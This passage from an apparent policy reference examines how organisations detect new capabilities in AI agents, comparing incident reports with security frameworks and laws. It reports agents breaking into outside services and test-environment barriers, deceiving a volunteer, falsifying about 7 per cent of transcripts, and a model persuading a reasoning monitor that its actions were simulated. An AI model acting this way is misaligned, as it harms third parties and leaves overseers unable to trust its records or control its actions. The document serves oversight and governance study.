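|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days, after earlier alerts | In part: new vulnerabilities, pooled work | In part: access to a shared service | In part: unsolvable tasks | Yes |
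| AISI | Up to 3 days | In part: outdated risk judgment | Yes: open internet | In part: faulty prompt in some runs | Yes |
| Anthropic | About 3 months for the April incident, 7 for the January one | Only the open connection | In part: no stated limits on targets | Yes: internet left open by mistake | Yes |
| Medicare | Up to 54 days | Unlikely | Unclear | None reported | Yes |
| Gym booking | Not published | Unclear | Probably: no approval step | None reported | Yes |

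An agent that behaves as its operators want rarely appears in an incident report, so the last column is less informative than it looks. The detection times are more informative. Live alerts uncovered the first two cases within days, while searches of old records took weeks or months to uncover Anthropic's incidents and the Medicare breach.

### What capability monitoring would have added

AISI's case is the best evidence for a reassessment trigger. If AISI had been required to review its decision on internet access when a stronger model arrived, somebody would have had to defend that decision before the test began. AISI now intends to require a justification each time. But restricting the agents to an approved list of websites would have prevented much of the harm without anyone measuring capability. AISI already had detailed network controls in all its other evaluations.

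At OpenAI, the useful evidence about capability came from incident responders rather than the test's score. By 5 July, they knew that agents could take over a service on which the sealed environment depended, and they repaired the weaknesses they had found. In a capability review, reviewers would have asked whether agents that could find one unknown flaw were likely to find another, and the answer might have kept the tests switched off on 7 July. This would have required a rule sending such findings to someone who could reconsider the whole set-up, but no new test.

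Whether monitoring for new capabilities would have helped in Anthropic's four incidents depends on what counts as a capability. More testing of the models' hacking skills would have added almost nothing. But an agent's access is part of its capability, and nobody knew that these agents could reach the internet. Checking their actual connections against the capability inventory would have revealed that access. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, so a working network barrier would also have been enough.

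In the Medicare case, capability monitoring could have helped mainly by changing which agents OpenAI watched closely. A general-purpose model that can break into websites keeps that ability when asked to look up medicine spending. An organisation that sorts its agents by job title would put a research assistant in a low-risk group, while one that sorts them by capability and access might not. The agent needed the internet for its work, so OpenAI could not have cut the connection, but it might have been able to filter the agent's requests.

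Better behaviour monitoring might have caught several of these cases sooner. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI had previously focused this monitoring on its internal coding agents rather than on research runs. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it when it already knew what to look for, and Wijk and colleagues did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

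Anthropic replayed its own incidents through several monitors. Its new blocking monitors, built to detect escapes from test environments, reliably caught the behaviour. The cyber filters on Fable 5 would have stopped all three main incidents, and the automatic approval system in Claude Code would have stopped two. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that most worried Anthropic, because the model insisted that everything was simulated and the monitor accepted this too.

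Agents may also tamper with the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated from the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Even if that is so, anyone who relies on an agent's transcript needs to know which version they are reading.

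### Capability beyond intended authority

One way to read all these cases is that the agents could do more than anyone meant to allow. OpenAI never authorised its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and AISI never authorised its agents to deceive a volunteer. Any relevant instructions the agents had did not physically stop them. On this view, the remedy is to limit what agents can do to what they are authorised to do, by removing connections, credentials and tools that the job does not need. An organisation can do this without knowing how capable the agent is, because a machine with no route to the internet contains an agent however good it is at hacking.

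The argument explains Anthropic's incidents well, but it is weaker as a general explanation because almost every useful agent can do something it is not permitted to do. The retailer's support agent, for example, could insult a customer in any reply it drafts. Because a gap between capability and authority is normal, a general explanation has to include why a particular gap was dangerous and why nobody closed it.

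People cannot sensibly decide what an agent should be allowed to do without some idea of what it is able to do. Suppose the retailer lets its agent's code tool download software from an internal server so that it can install programs. If the agent can find flaws in the server, this permission may also give it a route to everything the server can reach. The permission's practical effect therefore depends on an ability that the retailer has never measured. OpenAI was in a similar position. According to its report, its controls balanced security and usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time, and that understanding turned out to be wrong.

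A cautious organisation could avoid the problem by assuming the worst about every agent. OpenAI has moved in this direction since July. It designs its new test environments so that several independent barriers should still hold if an agent takes over any single component, which it may do through a flaw nobody has discovered. This approach doesn't require an exact measurement of capability, but it is expensive, and it is inconvenient because research agents often need outside software or web pages. Few companies would pay for several layers of isolation around an agent that books meeting rooms. Organisations therefore still need some knowledge of capability to decide which agents justify the expense.

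The reply is therefore strongest for Hugging Face, where a barrier failed because agents were better at finding flaws than OpenAI had allowed for. It has some force for AISI, which kept relying on an old judgment. It has little force for Anthropic's tests, which were meant to have no connection, or for the gym booking, where an approval step would have been enough.

Both sides of this argument can also overlook an agent's willingness to cause harm. In Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5.1 was less likely to act harmfully than a less capable predecessor, and OpenAI's models caused far less trouble when given different instructions. Mandatory monitoring for new capabilities alone would miss such changes, as well as the fall in refusals that Shao and colleagues measured.

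### Cases that nobody reported

Most of these incidents took place in tests or training, without the safeguards that customers' agents have. AISI found no clear sign of similar activity elsewhere, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyber attack. But nobody had told the Medicare agent to carry one out, and the gym customer was simply using an assistant.

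These results don't give a general rate for AI agents. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. Anthropic's July review found problems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The first rate is nearly 2,000 times the second, mainly because AISI gave every agent open internet access for a hard cyber challenge, while Anthropic's total included runs in which a connection was only a possibility. The retailer's support agent resembles neither group, so neither rate is a reliable estimate for it.

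The organisations involved also supplied most of the evidence. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, on dates and questions OpenAI had agreed in advance, and relied heavily on AI agents to go through transcripts too long for people to read. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say nothing important to their conclusions was lost except where they note it. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting. METR has since agreed with Anthropic to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period in question.

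Outsiders have found at least one episode that a company did not disclose. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had run a message board on a German wiki, whose moderators began deleting the pages in June. The activity stopped abruptly after people or entities linked to OpenAI visited the site, and the researchers who uncovered it inferred that staff had probably found out and shut the agents down. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's response that it had historically treated misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend) largely as a research question to be covered in research publications.

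There are probably many more cases. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day searching old records for more. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies, and wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. Much of this searching began only after the attack on Hugging Face, so the cluster of discoveries in July and August is poor evidence that agents suddenly became more dangerous that summer.

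Incident reports also tend to miss unknown capabilities. They record what agents did, mostly conspicuous actions such as crashing a service or sending data by an unusual route, so an unused ability never appears. Unknown capabilities play a small part in the table, but this is weak evidence that they are rare. Discovery also depends on somebody searching the records. If the retailer's support agent quietly broke into a supplier's website while checking a delivery date, the retailer would probably find out only if the supplier complained.

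## What security frameworks for agents ask for

Few companies write security rules for AI agents from scratch. The retailer would probably adopt a published framework, and its staff would look mainly for what the framework lists. A framework can have organisations search for new capabilities, or it can set out what they should do after finding one. A complete duty needs both, because rules about the response have no effect until somebody finds a new capability.

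### Advice from the Five Eyes agencies

In their 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warn that emergent capabilities make it hard to assess an AI system's risks fully before deployment. Agents may also combine tools in an unexpected order, turning a small error into a major security problem.

The agencies include the search for new capabilities in their advice on development, which is mainly for developers and vendors (the companies that sell agents). Besides elicitation, they recommend evaluating capabilities continuously during development. They also suggest testing how an agent performs with and without other agents present, and at different times.

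The retailer is an operator, and the advice for operators is mostly about behaviour. They should monitor the agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs, log every change to its identity and privileges, and compare its current goals with an approved baseline before it acts. They should also look for gaps between the agent's stated intentions and its actions. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems, so operators can check an agent's own reports against system logs. Like other behaviour monitoring, these measures would probably miss an ability the agent had not yet used.

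One item asks operators to regularly assess whether an agent can get around its safeguards, which is a narrow form of capability monitoring. If the retailer ran such a test in September, it could learn whether the agent can use the code tool to reach a blocked address. It would not learn whether the agent can write a convincing fraudulent message, because drafting messages is the agent's job and no safeguard blocks it.

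The deployment advice, also for vendors and operators, comes closer to a general duty. The agencies recommend security controls that address "emerging and evolving agent capabilities". They also suggest starting an agent with little autonomy and evaluating it continuously to decide when to expand or reduce its role. But they describe reducing its role as a response to failures, and an agent can gain a dangerous ability without failing at anything.

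The agencies refer operators to lists that can help them choose threats, maintained by OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, and MITRE, an American research organisation. They caution that OWASP's 2025 list for language models and MITRE's ATLAS concentrate on weaknesses in the models, so they may miss attacks unique to agents. OWASP also has a 2026 list for agentic applications. The retailer could learn from such a list that a malicious ticket may hijack the support agent, but not how much more a hijacked agent could do after June than before.

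The agencies phrase nearly all of this as recommendations, perhaps because they don't trust current tests enough to require companies to pass them. They describe evaluations of agents as sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly representative of real conditions, and say this makes reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible".

Until the tests improve, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and the ability to reverse an agent's actions ahead of efficiency. They also advise using agents only for low-risk tasks, which would reduce a company's need to know what its agents can do. But the retailer's agent became riskier between January and June because engineers gave it better ways to answer customers, which had been its task all along.

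### Compulsory monitoring in Australian agencies

The Australian Government uses firmer language in an addendum to its technical standard for AI, which says agencies "must" continuously monitor individual agents and how they interact with their environment. The addendum lists 13 things that this monitoring "may include", but new capabilities are not among them. The list includes goal drift, actions outside the permitted scope, unexpected behaviour, failed tool calls, tampering with memory, conflicts between agents and high processor use.

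An agency therefore has to monitor its agents but can largely choose what to monitor. The criterion also mentions "ongoing testing" but doesn't specify what the tests should measure, so a demanding auditor could read this as including capability tests, while a lenient one might accept a dashboard of response times and error messages.

Among the optional items, monitoring how agents interact with tools and memory would probably have alerted the retailer to the June code tool, and tracking changes in authorisations might have alerted it to the link to the billing agent. The April upgrade would have been harder to catch, because reporting on versions appears only among the possible features of a "control tower", a central system for overseeing agents that agencies "should" establish.

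The control tower might also ensure that each agent uses the best available model for its performance, cost and quality. An agency that did this well might change models several times a year. The monitoring statement doesn't link a change of model to reassessing what the agent can do, so the control tower could introduce new capabilities and still report no problems.

The Australian Government, in its introduction to the addendum, describes the purpose of monitoring more broadly, as detecting "drift, anomalies, and emerging risks". A new capability could reasonably count as an emerging risk, but the stated aim is to keep behaviour in line with the agent's objectives, which does not require searching for new capabilities.

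It is also not obvious how binding the "must" is. The Australian Government calls the addendum best-practice guidance and says agencies using agents "should" use it together with the main standard. Each criterion in that standard is either required or recommended. Its summary table requires agencies to evaluate existing reference architectures, which are model designs for a system, but only recommends that they monitor new ones. Although these criteria don't concern agents' capabilities, they are an example of a one-off check being worded more strongly than a continuing one. For agents, the Government has made the continuing check compulsory but hasn't specified what it should involve.

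### What an AIUC-1 certificate covers

An Australian standard for government agencies doesn't bind private companies, but their customers may insist on a certificate. AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American firm. According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, accredited outside auditors assess a company's controls, AIUC runs recurring technical tests on the agent, and AIUC issues the certificate after reviewing the results. AIUC acknowledges that it has a commercial interest in the spread of such assessments.

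LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* summarises the 49 controls in the January 2026 version of the standard, which cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. None of the summaries mentions new capabilities. AIUC released a newer version in mid-July, so the details may have changed.

Several of the January controls could still reveal a new capability. One of them, internal testing before deployment, applies to system changes that require formal review or approval. The April upgrade leads to a test if the retailer's procedures treat a new model as such a change, but the code tool added in June does not if they treat it as routine engineering. The notes that the agent saves over the summer would almost certainly go untested, because nobody submits them for approval.

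The standard also has independent testers examine an agent at least every three months. They look for harmful output, output outside the agent's intended scope, invented facts, risks that the customer has defined, and improper use of tools. In AIUC's example of a tool test, the assessor tries to get an agent to take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its scope. A tester who ran this test on the support agent in March and again in June could see whether the new model was better at getting round its limits. The test would therefore monitor any capability on the tester's list.

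Quarterly tests can leave a change untested for up to three months, though. If a change is equally likely at any point in the quarter, the average wait for the next test is a month and a half. At 10,000 tickets a month, the retailer's agent would handle about 15,000 tickets in that time, and up to 30,000 if the change came just after a test.

Between tests, certified companies monitor the agent's output continuously, but only for "defined risk categories". Each company sets these in its risk taxonomy, which lists the kinds of harmful or improper output its agent might produce and gives each a severity level. myctrl.tools' *Define AI risk taxonomy*, an unofficial copy of this requirement, marks the taxonomy as mandatory and has companies review it every quarter. Auditors can ask for meeting notes, a change log and the reasons for adding or removing a category.

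This review probably gives new capabilities their best chance of entering the AIUC-1 process. If someone at the July meeting asked what the code tool had made possible, the retailer could add the export of customer data to its taxonomy, and monitoring and independent testing would cover it from then on. But the copy lists emerging threats and incidents as the reasons for an update, so nobody at the meeting has to ask that question, and the minutes would be acceptable even if the review changed nothing.

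The control on suppliers has a similar gap. According to LatticeFlow, companies must check how the developers of their models handle data, protect personal information, secure their systems and comply with regulations. The retailer could complete all these checks without asking what the April model can do that the old one could not.

### A newly identified capability as a reason to reassess

AIUC recommended more to the Financial Stability Board than the January summaries of its own standard contain. The Board, which coordinates the work of national financial regulators, had proposed sound practices for using AI in finance. By AIUC's account, these already called for reassessment periodically and after certain events. AIUC recommended that the Board also define "material change" and explicitly link it to reassessment.

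AIUC's list of material changes includes new models and versions, safety settings, prompts, data sources, tools, permissions, memory, autonomy and hosting. It ends with changes in the threat environment, incidents, declining performance and "a newly identified capability". Every change to the retailer's agent is on this list, including those that didn't change its formal permissions. However, AIUC offered the list as advice, not as a rule of AIUC-1.

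The trigger for newly identified capabilities covers cases that the other triggers miss. Suppose that in October a researcher shows that the retailer's model, which has not changed since April, can hide instructions inside ordinary-looking text. No version number, tool or permission has changed, so no other technical trigger on the list would apply. Under AIUC's wording, the retailer would have to consider what the discovery means for its agent, but it would not have had to look for the ability or even follow the research.

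AIUC defines a material change as one "reasonably capable of altering" the risk, the effectiveness of a control or an earlier conclusion about the system, so the retailer could not wait for evidence of harm before reassessing. A workable rule for memory would also need a limit, such as a review every 500 notes or every month, whichever came first.

AIUC prefers a targeted reassessment if the institution can demonstrate that the rest of the system is unaffected. After adding the code tool, the retailer might retest access to data and the network, but not tone or accuracy. If it changed the model, it would struggle to show that any part was unaffected, because the model is involved in every decision the agent makes. Approving a model upgrade would therefore take much more work than approving a new tool, although the new tool may be the more dangerous change.

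If a change takes the agent outside its "operating envelope", AIUC would have the institution revisit the decision to deploy it before expanding its use. The envelope is the set of tasks, users, data, tools, limits and approval rules that the institution approved for the agent. It is close to what this reference has called authority, but also includes the conditions of monitoring. An agent can gain a great deal of capability without leaving its envelope, as the support agent did in April, so the envelope cannot replace the other triggers.

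AIUC also proposes measures of exposure that an institution could track without testing the model. They include the maximum value and speed of the transactions an agent can start, the number and sensitivity of the records it can reach, and the time needed to detect and reverse a mistake. If the billing system lets the support agent issue at most 20 refunds a day of $50 each, and the retailer needs three days to notice a problem, the retailer can lose at most $3,000 through refunds. That figure holds for the January model and any successor, provided the agent can't get around the limit. There is no similar calculation for a copied customer database, because the first copy may do all the damage.

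AIUC proposes dividing the work between developers and deployers. Authorities and industry would work towards consistent disclosures and notice of changes from providers, while each institution would assess its own agent with the tools and permissions that agent has. AIUC argues that assessing the model alone cannot establish whether a particular deployment is properly controlled. It sells assessments of deployed agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its argument can be judged separately from that interest.

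### Records of reasoning and records of action

The issuers disagree about what organisations should record. The Australian Government wants agents to produce transparent reasoning logs that people can audit, and the Australian Signals Directorate says operators should monitor agents' internal reasoning. AIUC would rely instead on records of execution: what the agent received and retrieved, which tools it called and with what settings, whose permissions it used, what people approved and what happened as a result. It notes that the reasoning a model displays may not match the steps it took, and that storing this reasoning can create privacy and security risks.

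AIUC has a good case when the purpose is to reconstruct an incident. In Anthropic's replay of the Mythos 5 incident, a monitor that read the model's reasoning accepted the model's mistaken belief that everything was simulated. A log of network connections doesn't include the model's reasoning, so it avoids this source of error.

A deployer looking for new capabilities has more reason to keep summaries of a model's reasoning than an auditor who only wants to know what happened. If an agent notices that it could email the customer database and decides against it, a record of its actions won't show this. Its reasoning might be the only warning the retailer gets before the agent, or someone manipulating it, goes ahead. The absence of such a thought would prove very little, though. AIUC would allow these summaries as unverified supplements to the main record.

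### Audits after changes, and a draft rule for catastrophic risks

Independent audits are another way to make an organisation re-examine its agent. Version 1.1 of the AI controls matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, requires organisations to have independent assessments carried out according to risk-based plans and "in response to significant changes or emerging risks". The guidelines for auditing providers of AI applications also set a minimum of one independent audit of the application's controls every 12 months.

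An annual audit in January would have missed everything that happened to the support agent until the following year, so catching those changes sooner depends on the phrase about significant changes. That phrase could cover a new model, a code tool or a newly discovered ability, but it also leaves a company free to decide that none of them was significant. AIUC's longer list would be harder to evade, because a company would have to explain why a listed change did not matter in its case.

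Auditors following the Alliance's guidelines check whether existing assurance reports included risks specific to AI. They also look for records of penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system, and of red teaming, in which specialists try to make it misbehave. Either could reveal a capability by accident. For example, a specialist hired only to test an internal server might get the support agent to run code against it, which the retailer would need to know.

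The clearest proposal for a compulsory control is CRA-MS-01, in a draft annex from the Alliance. It would require monitoring for new capabilities, but only in systems that could pose a catastrophic risk, so it would almost certainly leave out the retailer and most other companies that run agents. The Alliance has not adopted the annex, but it is a useful drafting model because it shows that the duty can be written as a numbered control instead of a general warning.

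The restriction reduces the work the control requires and focuses it on the worst outcomes. But like other capability thresholds, it is circular, because an organization must already know something about what a system can do to tell whether the control applies. A developer that tests its models for help with biological weapons would usually know whether a system belongs in the catastrophic category, while a deployer that connects an ordinary model to the controls of a chemical plant might not think to check.

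### The texts side by side

The table includes the World Economic Forum's rule that a named owner must approve material changes. It leaves out the framework by Khoo and colleagues, which is more about assessment than monitoring and would help with later changes only if a company repeated the assessment.

| Issuer and text | Addressee | What to monitor or review | Strength of wording | New capabilities named? |
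|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, on development | Developers and vendors | What the agent can do, by continuous evaluation and elicitation | Recommended | Yes |
| The same agencies, on operation | Vendors and operators | Actions, privileges, goals and outputs | "Should" and recommended | Only the ability to bypass safeguards |
| World Economic Forum, playbook | Companies adopting agents | Material changes in capability, access or context | Advice, binding if management adopts it | Yes, as changes in capability |
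| Australian Government, addendum on agents | Government agencies | Agents and how they interact with their environment | "Must", with optional examples | No |
| AIUC-1, January 2026, as summarised by LatticeFlow | Companies seeking the certificate | Output in defined risk categories, use of tools | Mandatory and supplemental controls | No |
| AIUC, proposal to the Financial Stability Board | Financial institutions | Material changes | Suggested | Yes, as a reassessment trigger |
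| Cloud Security Alliance, matrix 1.1 | Application providers | Significant changes and emerging risks, by independent audit | A requirement for those who adopt the matrix | No |
| CRA-MS-01, draft annex | Organisations with catastrophic-risk systems | New capabilities | Compulsory if adopted | Yes |

The frameworks with strong wording don't cover new capabilities. Australian agencies "must" monitor, and companies need to meet AIUC-1's mandatory controls to be certified, but neither has to look for previously unknown abilities. The texts that mention new capabilities are mostly advice, and the only exception in the table is a draft.

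A likely reason is that a search for unknown abilities is hard to audit. Drafters may prefer to require things an auditor can easily check, such as logs or the minutes of a quarterly review. Another reason may be that the field is new. Goal drift, abnormal behaviour and processor use resemble what security teams already monitor in other software, but ordinary programs rarely gain abilities that their programmers did not intend and nobody installed.

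The table also shows that the Five Eyes agencies ask developers and vendors to search for new capabilities, while AIUC proposes that the institution running the agent respond to them. A retailer that followed both recommendations would know what to do about a new capability but would still depend on its supplier to discover it, unless the retailer also tested the complete agent itself.

The eight rows are a small sample, and they are not independent. The Australian Signals Directorate is an agency of the Australian Government, two rows come from one set of guidance, and AIUC is responsible for two more. Other frameworks may balance their requirements differently. The comparison still shows that an organisation can comply with a demanding framework for agents without ever looking for a new capability.

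### Whether the wording changes anything

A strongly worded requirement does not necessarily produce better security. In its comments on the case studies in the Board's report, AIUC distinguishes between how a control was designed and whether it worked in practice, and asks for evidence of both. An auditor checking only that OpenAI had monitoring might well have been satisfied, because its detectors raised several alerts before the attack on Hugging Face.

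None of the texts in the table includes data on how organisations fared after adopting it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners support their advice with invented scenarios, which show how a failure might happen but not how often the recommended measures prevent one. LatticeFlow's catalogue has a place for tests of whether an agent passes each control, but LatticeFlow has not yet assigned any to AIUC-1. AIUC runs its own tests, and says that neither certification nor a more specific assessment guarantees safety.

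AIUC also warns that reliance on a few assessors or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". Suppose 200 certified companies run agents on the same model, and the quarterly test they all use misses an ability. All 200 would have the same weakness despite holding valid certificates. If each company had chosen its own tests, many might have tested badly, but some would probably have found the ability and could have warned the others. A uniform requirement improves the worst programmes but makes testing less varied.

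A recommendation can still have an effect, because a customer may write it into a contract or a court may treat well-known guidance as a sign of what a careful company would have done. Conversely, a company may meet a mandatory requirement with a dashboard that nobody reads. Counting verbs such as "must" and "should" is a reasonable way to find out what an organisation may omit, but it doesn't show what organisations actually do.

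Researchers could test directly whether a rule that names new capabilities works better than a general rule to monitor agents. They might recruit 40 companies, give each rule to half of them, and then secretly add a tool or a stronger model to a sealed copy of each company's agent. If 10 companies with the specific rule noticed within three months, against 4 with the general one, the specific rule would look much better. But even if the rules worked equally well, a difference at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in ten, so a convincing trial would need more companies or several planted changes at each.

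## What laws and developers' own policies require

The European Union already requires a handful of developers to keep checking their models for dangerous capabilities, and California requires some of the same companies to publish how they do it. The retailer has no such duty, because lawmakers have attached these duties either to the most powerful models or to a list of sensitive uses. That list doesn't include answering customers' complaints, even when the agent doing it can run code.

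### Developers of the most capable models in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for systems, which combine a model with an interface, tools and other parts. It has no category for agents, but the European Commission says both sets of rules apply to them, since an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) and count as a system.

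The EU AI Act's strictest rules for models cover general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs in this category, and the Commission can add others, based partly on their autonomy and use of tools. Since 2 August 2025, developers have had to evaluate these models using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyber attack. The Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting of the code assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would be affected.

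The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers how often developers must test, which Article 55 doesn't specify. Developers may follow the code to show that they comply with the article. Signatories run light evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points that they choose and justify. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training, wider access for users, more computing time per answer, or a change in affordances (what the model can reach and use). A developer that gave an existing model a web browser might therefore have to test it again, even without retraining it.

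A full assessment is due before release and again when a developer has reason to think the last one no longer holds. For its most capable models, a developer also updates its report to the Commission's AI Office at least every six months, with some exceptions, for example when nothing relevant has changed. It reviews its whole safety policy every 12 months, or sooner if a model's capabilities or propensities have changed materially. Propensities are what a model tends to do, so the Code covers both new abilities and the falling refusal rates that Shao and colleagues measured.

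This is the closest any law in force comes to requiring capability monitoring, but it leaves developers much discretion. They choose the trigger points, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that they also decide how much risk is acceptable. They must define their risk tiers in advance, which at least makes it harder to change them just before a release. A developer that doesn't sign the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with Article 55.

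The chapter applies to models, not systems, but Samwald and colleagues ask developers to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software into which customers may put the model. A developer can foresee that customers will let its model run code, but not that one retailer's code tool runs on a machine with a saved password for the shared drive.

### High-risk systems and the companies that run them

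The Act's second set of duties depends on what a system is for. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list covering eight areas including employment, education and critical infrastructure, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk, but the retailer's support agent is not.

Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops such a system and puts it on the market, or into use under its own name. *Article 72* of the Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also study how it interacts with other AI systems. *Recital 155*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, links this monitoring to risks from systems that continue to learn after release.

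The monitoring that Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires could reveal a new capability, particularly one that made a system less accurate or less secure. But the monitoring is meant to check that the system still complies with the Act, so performance data may show nothing wrong with a recruiting agent that has also become able to write malicious software. A conscientious provider would look for that ability as part of its cybersecurity work, though Article 72 doesn't require it to. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, which could still call for such a search.

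Deployers have a lighter duty under the European Commission's *Article 26*, which requires them to monitor the operation of a high-risk system "on the basis of the instructions for use". If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

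Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to monitor how an AI system behaves. A deployer might notice a new capability in its logs, but it doesn't have to look for one, and the quality of its monitoring depends on the provider's instructions.

None of this is fully in effect. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the high-risk rules. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the same dates for deployers. White & Case adds that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act. Article 72 is in Chapter IX, so the delay does not formally apply to it. But Article 72 requires providers to check their systems against requirements in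 Chapter III, so it probably has little practical effect until those requirements apply.

### When a change counts as substantial

The Act also has a reassessment trigger. A provider must have a high-risk system assessed again after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, works through what this might mean for systems that change often. (The paper belongs to a series from the think tank CERRE that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported, and all three have a stake in where the line falls. Schnurr takes sole responsibility for the conclusions.)

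In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. It then feeds the system attendance records and performance reviews so that it can also judge existing staff for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Schnurr thinks these changes would probably be substantial. He is less sure about a case like the April upgrade, where a vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version. That depends on whether the first assessment anticipated an update of that kind.

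A provider that describes future changes broadly in its first assessment will have fewer reassessments later, and Schnurr calls the breadth of that description a strategic choice. The exception for changes described in advance makes sense for a system that learns from use, since nobody could repeat the full assessment every time the system changed. The changes must still stay within the limits that the provider assessed. But an emergent capability is by definition one that nobody described beforehand, so a broad description shouldn't exempt it from reassessment.

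Assessing one system at a time can also miss important changes. Schnurr imagines a hospital in which one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and two others use that score to advise on anaesthetic doses and to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its model under a plan it declared in advance. Its own scores improve, but the other two systems now receive inputs outside the range on which their makers tested them. The ward alarms may have got worse even though no vendor has made a substantial modification.

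Schnurr wants the Commission to publish lists of changes that do and don't count. His own typology includes new tools, additional data sources, agent scaffolding and revised instructions that unlock new capabilities. He also points to draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. The question there is whether an update opens new routes for attack or makes known risks more likely, which is worth asking about a code tool.

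### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework explaining how they test whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, which broadly means a risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They must review the framework at least once a year.

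Large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments before or when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Each developer's own framework must explain how it decides what counts as "substantially modified." Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and gives the office in writing. Many companies use a model internally long before selling it, so this requirement covers a period that one tied to release would miss.

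SB 53 requires a developer to disclose how far it used third-party evaluators, but it doesn't require an outside audit, and the developer can report that it used no evaluators. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for any company above the revenue threshold.

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law. Both laws cover large developers and their published safety plans. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. The RAISE Act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

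The state laws and the Code overlap enough for one document to cover much of what they require. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the Code and, to a lesser extent, on SB 53 and companies' existing policies.

| Rule | Who has the duty | What they must check | When they must check again | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
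| EU Article 55 and the Code | Developers of models with systemic risk | Systemic risks, including changed capabilities | At chosen trigger points, before release, and when an assessment no longer holds | The Commission's AI Office |
| EU Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Performance and continued compliance | Throughout the system's life | Mainly national authorities |
| EU Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Operation, following the provider's instructions | While they use the system | Mainly national authorities |
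| California SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | Capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | For each new or substantially modified model | Attorney general, with no compulsory audit |

Only the third row concerns a company that merely uses an agent, and it is the row that asks least about capability.

### From a test result to a safeguard

Several developers had policies linking tests to safeguards before any law required them. The Frontier Model Forum says these policies usually have two stages. The developer first tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, the developer must add safeguards, test whether they work, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before continuing training or releasing the model.

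The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up new ones. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability also requires them during development, because such a model could do harm inside the company or after being stolen. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

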